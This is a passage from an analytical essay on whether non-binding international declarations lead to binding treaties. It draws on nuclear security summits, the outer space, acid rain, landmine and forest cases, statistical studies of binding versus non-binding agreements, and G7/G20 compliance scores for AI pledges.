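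Holgate calls this one of the most powerful gift baskets because governments promised to build the guidance into their own regulations. Doing so would make a voluntary standard binding under domestic law without a treaty. It is much less clear how many governments kept that promise, and Kutchesfahani and colleagues did not assess how far countries had carried out the joint statements they signed.

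Figures on security reviews suggest a small change at most. The IAEA's teams of foreign experts carried out about four reviews a year between 2010 and 2016 (27 in total), compared with between three and four a year over the previous fourteen years (48 in total). Holgate found little movement on the statement after 2016, despite repeated diplomatic pressure. Roth writes that by 2024 the commitments had faded, and that of the countries with weapons-usable material, only Japan had a review scheduled.

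Voluntary contributions to the IAEA's nuclear security fund grew from €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016. The agency's regular budget for nuclear security, which its members must agree on, rose only from €4.1 million to €5.4 million.

### What happened after 2016

Russia attended the first three summits but not the fourth. In late 2014 it announced that it would stay away, complaining that the hosts had too much control and that the work belonged with the IAEA. Its relations with the West had collapsed after it annexed Crimea in March 2014. Kile's *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security* counts 52 countries at the last summit, only one fewer than in 2014. But the forum had lost one of the two countries with by far the largest stocks of nuclear material.

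The leaders had already agreed that the 2016 summit would be the last, partly because they were tired of the meetings. They left action plans for five organisations, including the IAEA and Interpol, and a contact group in which senior officials would keep working together. The Stanley Foundation (2016), an American policy institute, expected the voluntary pledges, progress reports and contact group to last. By 2020, according to Roth, the contact group was "floundering" as it looked for new leaders, and many of the action plans were incomplete. India had not held a follow-up summit it had promised for 2018.

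The IAEA's ministerial conferences were supposed to take over as the main forum. The agency held the first in 2013, while the summits were still under way, and others in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The number of ministers rose from 34 at the first to a record 53 at the third, but they brought fewer and weaker promises than leaders had brought to the summits. Holgate argues that the IAEA's larger membership was not to blame, because in 2016 the governments arguing over funding, military material and disarmament were mostly the ones that had been active in the summits.

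In 2024, for the first time, the ministers failed to agree on a declaration. More than 130 states attended, and one of them, Iran, blocked the text, as Davenport reported in *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (2024). Diplomats told Roth that Iran had objected to language on gender diversity. Australia and Kazakhstan, which chaired the conference, issued the text as a joint statement instead, and most of the other governments endorsed it. Roth thinks this may be a worthwhile trade, since a statement that does not need everyone's approval can be more ambitious. The next conference is due in 2028.

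Another forum, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, stopped work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Russia had founded it in 2006, and it had grown to 89 members. The United States and Romania set up a replacement without Russia, China or India. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026) reports that 63 of the countries it tracks are members of the new body.

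The Nuclear Threat Initiative has scored countries' nuclear security in an index since 2012. In 2023 it reported that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material had fallen by 2.5 points out of 100, the first fall since the index began. Eight countries had increased their stocks, including France, India, Russia and the United Kingdom. However, it found a rise of 3.5 points among countries in the Global South with no such material, partly because ten of them had ratified the amended convention.

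The latest edition, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), describes a dramatic deterioration in security in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia's score fell mainly because it had suspended cooperation and was producing more material. The American score fell further than any country's ever had between editions, mainly because the US nuclear regulator had lost some of its independence. Twelve other countries have improved their own security and helped other governments. Forty-seven countries have still not ratified the amended convention.

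These scores are an imperfect measure of what the summits achieved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment* explains that the index relies on public information about laws, policies and stocks, and also considers political stability, corruption and armed conflict. A war can therefore lower a country's score even if its government has kept every pledge. The summits also had not set out to protect the American regulator's independence. But suspended cooperation and growing stocks directly concern what the leaders had promised to work on.

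### Why some gains lasted

Holgate considers many of the achievements permanent, but admits that momentum slowed and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. She helped to run the summits and later returned to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so she had reasons both to defend the summits' record and to warn that more work was needed. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) named stronger international organisations as a major legacy, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) emphasised that responsibility for nuclear security had fallen from heads of state to lower levels of government.

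These assessments are compatible because governments had made two kinds of promise. A country that ships out its HEU and converts its reactor to ordinary fuel has to act only once, and reversing the change would be expensive. It has little opportunity to cheat later, so the promise can last after the meetings end. Security reviews, staff training and cooperation between rivals have to continue year after year. Governments had been doing these things partly because their leaders would soon meet again, which was no longer true after 2016.

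Shipments of highly enriched uranium are also much easier to observe than the quality of a country's guards, which governments keep secret for good reason. The United States helped pay for removal in countries that might have refused to fund it themselves. Neither advantage applied to the largest stocks, which belonged to military programmes that the summits did not cover.

Cooperation between the United States and Russia was essential, and it had begun to break down before the summits ended. The other participants had no leverage to bring Russia back. Russia had already ratified the amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 2008, and it lost no trade or aid by skipping the 2016 summit in Washington.

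## Declarations that became treaties, and some that did not

The nuclear security summits helped to bring an existing amendment into force but produced no new treaty. On ozone, by contrast, governments wrote the Helsinki deadline into binding law within thirteen months. Defenders of declarations prefer to cite cases like ozone, which show that a treaty can follow a declaration but not how often this happens.

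### Why famous successes cannot settle the question

Suppose a historian studies ten treaties and finds that a declaration came before each of them. The historian still can't tell how often declarations were followed by treaties without knowing how many declarations governments issued on comparable subjects. If they issued 20, the rate was half, but if they issued 500, it was only 2 per cent. The historian would also need to know how often governments reached treaties on subjects where they had issued no declaration. If that rate was 2 per cent too, the 500 declarations may have added nothing.

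Choosing cases by their outcome can also suggest false reasons for success. If all ten successful declarations had a deadline, the deadlines might seem to explain their success, even if most of the 490 that failed had one too.

This distortion comes from the researcher's choice of cases. It adds to the selection effect, which comes from governments' choice of what to sign. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, count the selection effect among the main obstacles to measuring what environmental agreements achieve. One way to reduce both problems is to compare binding and non-binding texts on the same subject, as scholars have done with the North Sea declarations on marine pollution. Case histories are still useful for showing how a declaration becomes a treaty, provided they include failures. Failures are harder to find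 because few people write the history of a declaration that nobody followed up. Six of the seven cases compared here led to binding rules of some kind, surely a higher share than among declarations in general.

### Outer space, 1963 to 1967

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and within a few years governments were discussing rules for space at the United Nations. In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a declaration of basic principles. Most of its provisions survived in the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously in December 1963. Members agreed that no country could claim the Moon or any other part of space, that each state would be responsible for its own launches and those of its companies, and that states would help astronauts in distress.

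For the next two years the UN's space committee worked mainly on liability for accidents and the rescue of astronauts, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. In December 1965 the General Assembly asked the committee to consider a binding agreement on the principles themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts in June 1966, and the General Assembly approved the Outer Space Treaty six months later. It opened for signature in January 1967, just over three years after the declaration, and entered into force that October.

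The treaty repeated much of the declaration. Its main addition was a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon, as NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* summarises it. The General Assembly had already made a non-binding call in October 1963 for states not to put such weapons in orbit, after both superpowers said they did not intend to. The People's Republic of China, which did not yet hold China's seat at the UN, was at first the only major power outside the treaty. It joined in 1983.

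There is little evidence that either text changed what the superpowers did. Neither superpower could have colonised the Moon in the 1960s, and a warhead in orbit had few military advantages over a missile on the ground, which was cheaper and easier to control. Nobody has found a nuclear weapon in orbit since, but the superpowers might not have put one there even without the ban. The ban may now face a harder test. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban.

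The declaration saved time because the negotiators in 1966 already had wording that both superpowers had accepted, so they could concentrate on what was new. But the same agreement between the superpowers made both texts possible, and it is hard to say how much longer a treaty would have taken without the declaration.

### Sulphur, 1984 and 1985

Sulphur dioxide from power stations and smelters causes acid rain, often in another country. In 1979 European and North American governments signed a framework convention on air pollution that set no emission limits. In June 1983 Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that the convention's members cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993.

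Much of Canada's acid rain came from the United States, and talks with Washington were making little progress. In March 1984 Canada invited nine European governments to Ottawa, where all ten promised to make the 30 per cent cut and became known as the 30% Club. Time's *Diplomacy* reported that the members hoped to pressure other countries, principally the United States, into adopting similar controls. The Reagan administration wanted more research first, and an American environmental official said the agreement might intensify the debate but would not clarify it much.

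West Germany had opposed the framework convention in the 1970s, but changed its position in 1982 after reports that air pollution was killing its forests. It held a larger conference in Munich in June 1984, where the Soviet Union and its allies gave general support to the 30 per cent cut. In *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history written by participants, the German negotiator Dieter Jost recalls that a very simple calculation persuaded officials in Munich in one afternoon and evening. Filters removed 80 to 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from a power station's smoke, so fitting them to every plant would cut most countries' emissions by about 30 per cent. The target was therefore based on what filters could achieve, with little attention to how much acid the lakes and forests could tolerate.

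In July 1985, less than sixteen months after the Ottawa meeting, governments signed a binding protocol in Helsinki with the same target. A British minister listed 21 signatories that November (Hansard, 1985), though Jost counts 19. The United States, Britain and Poland stayed out. Britain said it was aiming for a 30 per cent cut by the end of the 1990s and, according to Hansard, complained that the protocol ignored British reductions made before 1980.

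Every party met the target, and most exceeded it. But the Soviet Union had already planned to cut emissions in its European territory by at least 43 per cent by 1993, mainly by replacing coal and oil with natural gas. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet negotiator, explains that this plan allowed his government to support the Nordic proposal. The United States did not act until 1990, when Congress passed a law to bring emissions 40 per cent below the 1980 level. By then the government had spent most of a decade on its own research into acid rain.

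Statisticians disagree about whether the protocol reduced emissions. In *Do collective actions clear common air?* (2011), Aakvik and Tjøtta used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 to compare those that had ratified the protocol with those that had not, and found no significant effect. Isaksen (2018) listed two other studies with the same result, but used a different method to estimate what emissions would have been without the protocol and concluded that it had caused sizeable reductions. These studies all measured the effect of the binding protocol, so they don't show whether the 1984 declaration had any effect of its own.

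The declaration contributed most clearly to the negotiations. Nine months after the Nordic proposal was made, ten governments showed that they would go ahead without the United States or Britain. After that, the reluctant governments were less able to prevent a protocol, although they could still stay out of it.

### Forests, 1992

The G7 proposed a global forest convention in 1990 and thought governments could conclude it at the Earth Summit in Rio two years later. By then, Ruis recounts, governments could not even agree on whether to negotiate one. Malaysia and India led the opposition, arguing that forests were a national resource and that rich countries which had cleared much of their own land were asking poorer ones to give up income from timber and farming without compensation.

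Governments settled for the Forest Principles, whose official title begins "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles". The text covers conservation, trade, aid and the rights of forest peoples, but sets no target or deadline for reducing deforestation. Governments kept meeting in two successive UN forums between 1995 and 2000 (Desai, 2011), and then in a permanent one. Malaysia later came to support a convention and the United States came to oppose one, but the two sides never agreed on enough to begin negotiations. In 2007 governments adopted another non-binding text.

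Thirty-four years after Rio there is still no global forest treaty. European governments began negotiating a regional one in 2011 and gave up two years later. Mackenzie (2012), in *Future Prospects for International Forest Law*, concluded that none of the laws, institutions and programmes created since 1992 had significantly reduced deforestation. Brazil cut forest loss in the Amazon by about 80 per cent between 2004 and 2012, but mostly through domestic policing, satellite monitoring and new protected areas.

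Governments wrote the Forest Principles after the attempt at a treaty had broken down, and several signed because the text was an alternative to a treaty, so it would be unfair to treat the principles simply as a first stage that failed. Shaffer and Pollack's warning that soft law can help governments resist hard law seems to apply here. However, opponents had already blocked a convention, so the text probably did little to prevent one.

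### Landmines, 1996 and 1997

In May 1996 governments finished revising the landmine rules in a UN convention on conventional weapons. They worked by consensus, so the states that relied most on mines could block a ban. Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to a conference in Ottawa that October. Fifty took part, and the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* reports that 48 agreed to a declaration calling for "the earliest possible conclusion of a legally binding international agreement". At the close, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, unexpectedly challenged all the participants to return in December 1997 to sign that agreement.

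Axworthy worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists that won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. By the time governments met in Oslo in September 1997 to finish the text, more than a hundred supported a ban. The United States joined the talks late and asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and a looser withdrawal clause. The other governments refused, and the US delegation withdrew. According to the Arms Control Association, Axworthy said the remaining governments "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

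In December 1997, fourteen months after the Ottawa Declaration, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. It took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. The treaty bans members from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, and requires them to destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. It has few provisions for verifying compliance.

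Members' behaviour has changed more visibly than in the space and sulphur cases. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites the latest count by the campaign's research arm, which found that 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines between them. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory. Some armies would have retired old mines anyway, and rich donors paid for much of the clearance, but countries do not usually destroy working weapons on this scale just to save on storage costs. Some non-members also became more cautious. The United States, for example, used hardly any anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had begun to restrict them before the treaty existed.

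### Chemicals, military exercises and the Arctic

Three other cases took longer to produce binding rules.

In 1989 two UN agencies introduced a voluntary procedure for trade in dangerous chemicals. Importing countries could say whether they would accept each pesticide or industrial chemical on a list, and exporting countries were supposed to respect the answer. Developing countries, which often lacked the means to test chemicals themselves, pressed for legal force. At the 1992 Rio summit, governments set a goal of having a binding procedure by 2000. They signed the Rotterdam Convention in 1998 and kept the voluntary procedure running until the treaty took effect in 2004. The United States signed but has not ratified. The convention made an existing practice binding and gave importers better information, but it bans no chemicals. Adding a chemical to the list requires consensus, and a few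 countries have repeatedly used that rule to keep one form of asbestos off it.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was a non-binding agreement among 35 countries, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every state in Europe. They promised 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Western and neutral governments later pushed for stricter rules. In Stockholm in 1986 the participants extended the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and accepted inspections that they could not refuse. The new rules were still non-binding, but American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the next year. A binding treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe followed in 1990. Russia stopped applying it in 2007 and left in 2023.

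The Arctic Council also began with a declaration signed in Ottawa, in 1996. Its eight members, including the United States and Russia, later used the council to negotiate binding agreements on search and rescue (2011), oil spills (2013) and scientific cooperation (2017). Escudé's *The Strength of Flexibility* credits the council's informality for making agreement easier, but calls the texts on rescue and oil spills "fairly open-ended". Members debated for three sessions before deciding to make the rescue agreement binding. It divides the region into zones of responsibility and improves coordination, which all eight wanted. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other seven members suspended most of their work with it.

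### How the cases compare

The table shows how each case rated on the five conditions for a durable promise when governments issued the declaration. "Not needed" means nearly every state that mattered was already taking part.

| Declaration | Few essential parties | Observable behaviour | Affordable compliance | Meetings and deadlines | Leverage over outsiders | Time to binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
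| Outer space, 1963 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not needed | 3 years |
| Sulphur, 1984 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 16 months |
| Landmines, 1996 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | 14 months |
| Forests, 1992 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | None after 34 years |
| Chemicals, 1989 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | 9 years |
| Helsinki, 1975 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not needed | 15 years |
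| Arctic, 1996 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not needed | 15 years |

Manageable compliance is the only condition that all six successes met and the Forest Principles did not. One failure is weak evidence, and the ratings are rough judgements by someone who knows how each case ended. The pattern also weakens the case for declarations, since compliance was manageable in the space and sulphur cases partly because the main parties had already planned to do most of what they promised.

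Firm deadlines seem to have sped up treaties. The sulphur and landmine declarations had the firmest dates and led to treaties fastest, as did the resolution that set a date for the Montreal conference. But governments may be more willing to set deadlines they already expect to meet. None of the six successes depended much on leverage over outsiders, which suggests that declarations can lead to treaties without it. That doesn't mean treaties can keep their members without leverage once those members' interests change.

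### Going ahead without the largest powers

The landmine campaigners avoided the consensus rule by gathering only governments that already wanted a ban, and got a strict treaty in fourteen months. Supporters of a ban on cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area, did the same. In February 2007, 46 governments declared in Oslo that they would conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and they did. MAG (2026), a mine clearance charity, says the landmine ban inspired that treaty. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

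Turning a declaration into a treaty works best when members benefit from their own restraint regardless of what other countries do. A country that clears its minefields gets safer farmland even if China keeps its stockpile of landmines. The approach works less well when members' safety depends on the countries that stay out, which is the problem with AI statements that the United States or China has not signed.

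For some members of the landmine treaty, that dependence returned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership brings a country 1 unit of benefit through reputation and good relations, while having no mines would do it 20 units of harm if a hostile neighbour invaded. Membership is worthwhile as long as the chance of invasion is below 1 in 20. A country bordering Russia has to consider this calculation, though Portugal can ignore it. Finland did not join until 2012, and by 2015 it had destroyed about a million mines.

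Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the security situation in their region. The last of the five withdrawals took effect in February 2026. Finland now intends to buy roughly as many mines as it destroyed, according to Overton's *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026). Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. It instead declared that it had suspended the treaty, a step that Landmine Monitor (2025) calls unlawful. Ukraine has used mines during the war, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The United States decided in November 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines even though Ukraine was a member of the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce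 ban* (2025).

Only five of the treaty's 166 members have left, and Lebanon has joined, bringing membership to 162. No country outside Russia's neighbourhood has left. But most of the remaining members have no immediate use for mines, so their continued membership is weak evidence that the treaty restrains governments that want mines.

Legal force made some difference to the exits. Parliaments had to debate them in public, and each government had to give six months' notice. The five stayed for more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though it is unclear whether the law held them back or they had not yet decided that they needed mines. Six months is short compared with the decades of campaigning and clearance it took to put the treaty into practice. A notice period had already failed to stop Lithuania from becoming the first country to leave the cluster bomb treaty,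 in March 2025.

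## Statistical and paired comparisons of binding and non-binding agreements

Legal force can slow a government's exit from an agreement, as it did with the Mine Ban Treaty. It is harder to tell from case histories whether legal force makes governments do more while they remain in an agreement, because a landmine treaty and a forest declaration differ in much more than legal status. Some researchers have therefore compared binding and non-binding agreements on the same subject, and others have looked for patterns across many agreements.

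### Why ambitious goals come more easily without legal force

*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compares soft and hard institutions in three fields: North Sea protection, cross-border air pollution, and fishing subsidies. In each field, governments had worked on the same problem through both kinds of institution.

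The countries around the North Sea had two binding conventions, one from 1972 on dumping waste at sea and one from 1974 on pollution from land. From 1984 their ministers also met at separate conferences, which issued non-binding declarations. In London in 1987 the ministers promised to cut the nitrogen and phosphorus reaching vulnerable parts of the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995, and to do the same for hazardous substances carried by rivers. They also agreed to stop burning toxic waste on ships by the end of 1994.

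Skjærseth and colleagues confirm that governments agree on ambitious goals more easily in soft settings. Theorists usually say this is because governments can skip ratification and worry less about the cost of compliance, but the three cases gave more support to the explanation that soft settings let governments choose more freely who takes part and which sectors to focus on. For example, only North Sea states had to agree at the conferences, whereas the convention on land-based pollution also included Spain and Portugal, which had less reason to pay for a cleaner North Sea.

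Some of the 1987 goals then became binding. In 1990 ministers brought the deadline for ending the burning of waste at sea forward to 1991, and the commission that ran the dumping convention made the new date binding. The European Community adopted binding directives in 1991 on sewage treatment and on nitrates from farms. By 1995 most North Sea countries had roughly halved their phosphorus, largely by treating sewage and changing detergents. Nearly all of them missed the nitrogen target, because much of the nitrogen came from farming. The two targets had the same legal status and deadline, so the difference in results most likely came from the cost of changing how farmers worked.

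An ambitious declaration can also pressure reluctant governments when they negotiate binding rules. Skjærseth and colleagues found that this works only under certain conditions, such as when the subject is politically prominent and there is reasonable agreement about the risks and options. This pressure didn't work on Britain, which stayed out of the 1985 sulphur protocol that followed the Ottawa declaration.

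Binding agreements had an advantage when governments carried out their promises. Governments negotiate and prepare binding rules more thoroughly, so they are more likely to change their behaviour, unless they weakened the target to reach agreement. They weakened the target in Sofia in 1988, when they signed a binding protocol that only froze emissions of nitrogen oxides (gases from engines and power stations) at 1987 levels. Twelve of the governments also signed a non-binding declaration promising a 30 per cent cut by 1998, and several of them missed it.

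Part of hard law's advantage comes from intrusive verification and review. Skjærseth and colleagues think governments can also build these into soft institutions. The 1986 Stockholm rules on military exercises support this view, since they were non-binding but included inspections that no participant could refuse.

In 1999, governments adopted a voluntary plan to reduce excess fishing capacity, but they did not agree on a binding World Trade Organization treaty on fisheries subsidies until 2022. The treaty entered into force in September 2025 and bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overexploited stocks. Governments are still negotiating over most of the subsidies that keep fleets too large.

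### The Sofia Protocol and an overlapping EU directive

Countries that joined the Sofia Protocol appear to have cut their emissions more than countries that did not, but many members also had to obey European Union rules on the same pollution. A University of Oslo study, *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions*, tries to separate the effects of the protocol and the EU rules using difference-in-differences. This method tests whether emissions fell more in countries that accepted a rule than in countries that did not.

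Suppose, with invented numbers, that three equally large groups of countries all start with emissions of 100.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the protocol and the directive | 100 | 75 | −25 |
| Under the protocol only | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Under neither | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The protocol's members cut their emissions by 17.5 on average and the others by 10, but the directive explains the whole difference of 7.5. Countries that had only the protocol did no better than those that had neither. The directive's effect is a cut of 15.

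The Oslo study found this kind of pattern. The protocol's apparent effect came from the overlapping EU directive, and the researchers suggest that the EU's enforcement power is a likely reason. The European Commission can take a government to court for breaking a directive, but nobody could do much to a country that broke the protocol.

The method assumes that emissions in all the groups would have followed parallel paths without the rules. That assumption fails if the governments keenest on regulation also accepted the strictest rules, which is the selection effect again. The Oslo researchers report that governments' enthusiasm for regulation can help explain why soft and hard institutions differ in effectiveness.

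The Sofia Protocol is a binding treaty, which the researchers call "soft" because it relies on managing compliance instead of enforcing it. Their result therefore does not prove that non-binding declarations fail. It suggests that a treaty without much enforcement may achieve little, as did two of the studies of the 1985 sulphur protocol.

### Cleaner rivers under binding agreements

*Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019) is the most direct statistical test of the effect of legal force. It studies European rivers that flow from one country into another, where the upstream country has little reason to pay for sewage treatment because its neighbour gets the benefit. Köppel and Sprinz chose rivers because this problem has the same structure everywhere, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of an agreement's legal form.

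They measured how much oxygen microbes use over five days while breaking down organic waste in a water sample. A fairly clean river has a reading of 1 to 2 milligrams per litre, and a reading above 5 indicates pollution, usually from poorly treated sewage. They used only monitoring stations within five kilometres of a border. Their data cover 39 rivers, 15 binding agreements and 9 non-binding ones, and the main analysis runs from 1990 to 2007. Like the Oslo researchers, they used difference-in-differences, with rivers that had no agreement as the comparison group. They also controlled for income, democracy, trade, population density and EU membership.

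Binding agreements improved water quality by 0.30 on the study's logarithmic scale. If the scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, pollution readings were about 26 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 12 to 38 per cent. The estimate for the nine non-binding agreements was almost exactly zero. Its margin of error runs from about 9 per cent less pollution to 11 per cent more, which makes a large benefit from these agreements unlikely.

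Köppel and Sprinz then divided the agreements by how precise they were and how much monitoring and dispute settlement they provided for.

| Type of agreement | Estimated improvement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, precise and monitored | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Binding, vague and weakly monitored | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Non-binding, precise and monitored | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Non-binding, vague and weakly monitored | 0.04 | 0.11 |

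Only the first of these estimates is clearly different from zero in the basic analysis. Köppel and Sprinz conclude that precise, monitored treaties work better than every other combination. The order of the estimates is consistent with that conclusion, but their margins of error are wide and overlap heavily. A precise, monitored declaration could be nearly as good as a treaty, but nine non-binding agreements are too few to tell.

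Comparisons of this kind also measure only what declarations achieve by themselves, so they miss any help declarations give countries in reaching treaties, which is the main benefit their defenders claim. The Danube was the only river basin in the sample where countries began with a non-binding agreement. They signed a declaration on managing its water in 1985 and a binding convention in 1994. If the declaration helped them reach the convention, the comparison still attributes any later improvement to the convention alone.

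Some of the side results are odd too. EU membership was associated with no improvement or with dirtier water, although new members had to accept EU environmental law. When Köppel and Sprinz controlled for upstream treatment plants, they lost nearly half their observations, and the precise, monitored treaties then seemed to make rivers much worse, which they attribute to the missing data. Treatment plants are also the main way an agreement could clean a river, so controlling for them would hide part of any real effect. Legal form appears to have mattered, but adding the agreements to the basic model raised the share of variation in water quality it explained only from 77.1 to 77.4 per cent.

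### Easy and difficult promises

Three smaller studies suggest that the difficulty of a promise matters at least as much as its form. In *Soft Law, Solid Implementation?*, Soltvedt (2017) used interviews and documents to trace how the Norwegian government handled six non-binding Arctic Council recommendations, three on climate change and three on shipping. Norway carried out several. Precise wording, monitoring and the involvement of interested groups all seemed to help, but the most important factor was how easy it was to cooperate on the underlying problem.

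The World Health Organization's 2010 code on recruiting health workers dealt with a harder problem, because it ran against the interests of the governments that were supposed to carry it out. Under the code, rich countries were asked to voluntarily restrain their hiring of doctors and nurses from poorer countries that were short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* surveyed informants in four rich countries. After eleven months, most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, and after four years most still reported none. The study had no binding code to compare it with.

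Norway and Sweden are similar enough to make a useful pair. *Internationalization of Protected Areas in Norway and Sweden* compares how international rules and norms influenced their nature reserves. The two countries responded in much the same way to the legal rules that applied to both. The non-legal norms, however, strengthened traditional conservation in Sweden and local communities' use of the land in Norway. Each country took from the norms what suited its existing policy. This is a weakness for international coordination, since a declaration can influence every signatory and still leave their policies further apart.

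### Do treaties work, and why do governments avoid them?

These comparisons assume that treaties are worth imitating. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) questioned this assumption in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The work took ten years, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, an advocacy group. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

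Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature under governments' control that seemed likely to make these treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, therefore advise policymakers to use it more. The success of trade treaties fits the theory of Downs and colleagues, since a government can usually see when a partner has raised its tariffs and can raise its own in response.

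The treaties that worked seemed to do so more by spreading norms among governments than through slower legal processes. This is mildly encouraging for declarations, which can also spread norms. But the review included no non-binding agreements for comparison, so it can't show that declarations do any better. Averaging over many treaties also obscures individual successes such as the Montreal Protocol, and 224 evaluations cover only a small part of the more than 250,000 existing treaties.

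Governments have been turning away from treaties for reasons that have little to do with this research. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway built the first two databases of American non-binding agreements for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023). One covers joint statements and communiqués, and the other covers more formal texts. Many of the formal texts were not public, so the researchers sent freedom of information requests to more than twenty federal agencies and sued three departments. The databases contain over 3,000 agreements.

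President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about 5. Trump sent five during the first three and a half years of his first term. Other binding agreements, which presidents can make without the Senate's two-thirds vote, have also declined. When Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he said "you can't pass a treaty anymore". A president can make a non-binding agreement on almost any subject without asking Congress, and until September 2023 had no general duty to report or publish it. Officials and experts abroad told Bradley and colleagues that a similar shift had occurred in many other countries.

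These figures make binding and non-binding agreements harder to compare. If presidents choose declarations because the Senate blocks treaties, a non-binding text does not necessarily mean that the government lacked commitment, and the popularity of declarations is not evidence that they work. The databases provide some of the counts missing from case histories, but they cover only one country, and counting agreements does not show how many led to binding rules.

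### How researchers score G7 and G20 pledges

The G7 and the G20, the two main clubs of large economies, work almost entirely through non-binding declarations, and researchers at the University of Toronto have scored their pledges for decades. For each pledge, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the pledge. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, give the formula that turns an average score S into a percentage P:

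P = 50 × (S + 1)

Suppose that 12 of 20 members comply fully, 6 comply partly and 2 fail. The average score is (12 − 2)/20 = 0.5, which converts to 50 × (0.5 + 1) = 75 per cent, although only 60 per cent of the members fully kept the promise. Ten full and ten partial results would also give 75 per cent, as would fifteen full results and five failures. If every member had only started work, the score would be 50 per cent.

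*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the G7's latest compliance score as 80 per cent, for the 2025 summit in Canada. This is the lowest final score since at least 2020, down from 96 per cent for 2023 and 92 per cent for 2024. For the G20's 2024 summit in Rio, Wu and Kaur report 70 per cent, close to the G20 Research Group's all-time average of 71 per cent. The European Union and the host, Brazil, each scored 92 per cent, while the United States scored 27 per cent.

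Compliance with AI pledges has been higher than with most others. The G7's overall average is 78 per cent, but Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, puts the average for four assessed AI pledges at 92 per cent. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed one more AI pledge, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen assessed another two. The average for all seven is about 91 per cent. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) rated all 20 members fully compliant with an AI pledge.

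| Summit | What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7, 2018 | Training and reskilling programmes for new jobs | 75% |
| G7, 2019 | To keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| G7, 2021 | To aim to rally partners around a human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| G7, 2023 | A working group to discuss generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |
| G20, 2023 | To promote cooperation and further discussions on governing AI | 100% |
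| G7, 2024 | To work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| G7, 2025 | To sustain investment in AI adoption by smaller firms | 88% |
| G7, 2025 | To adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

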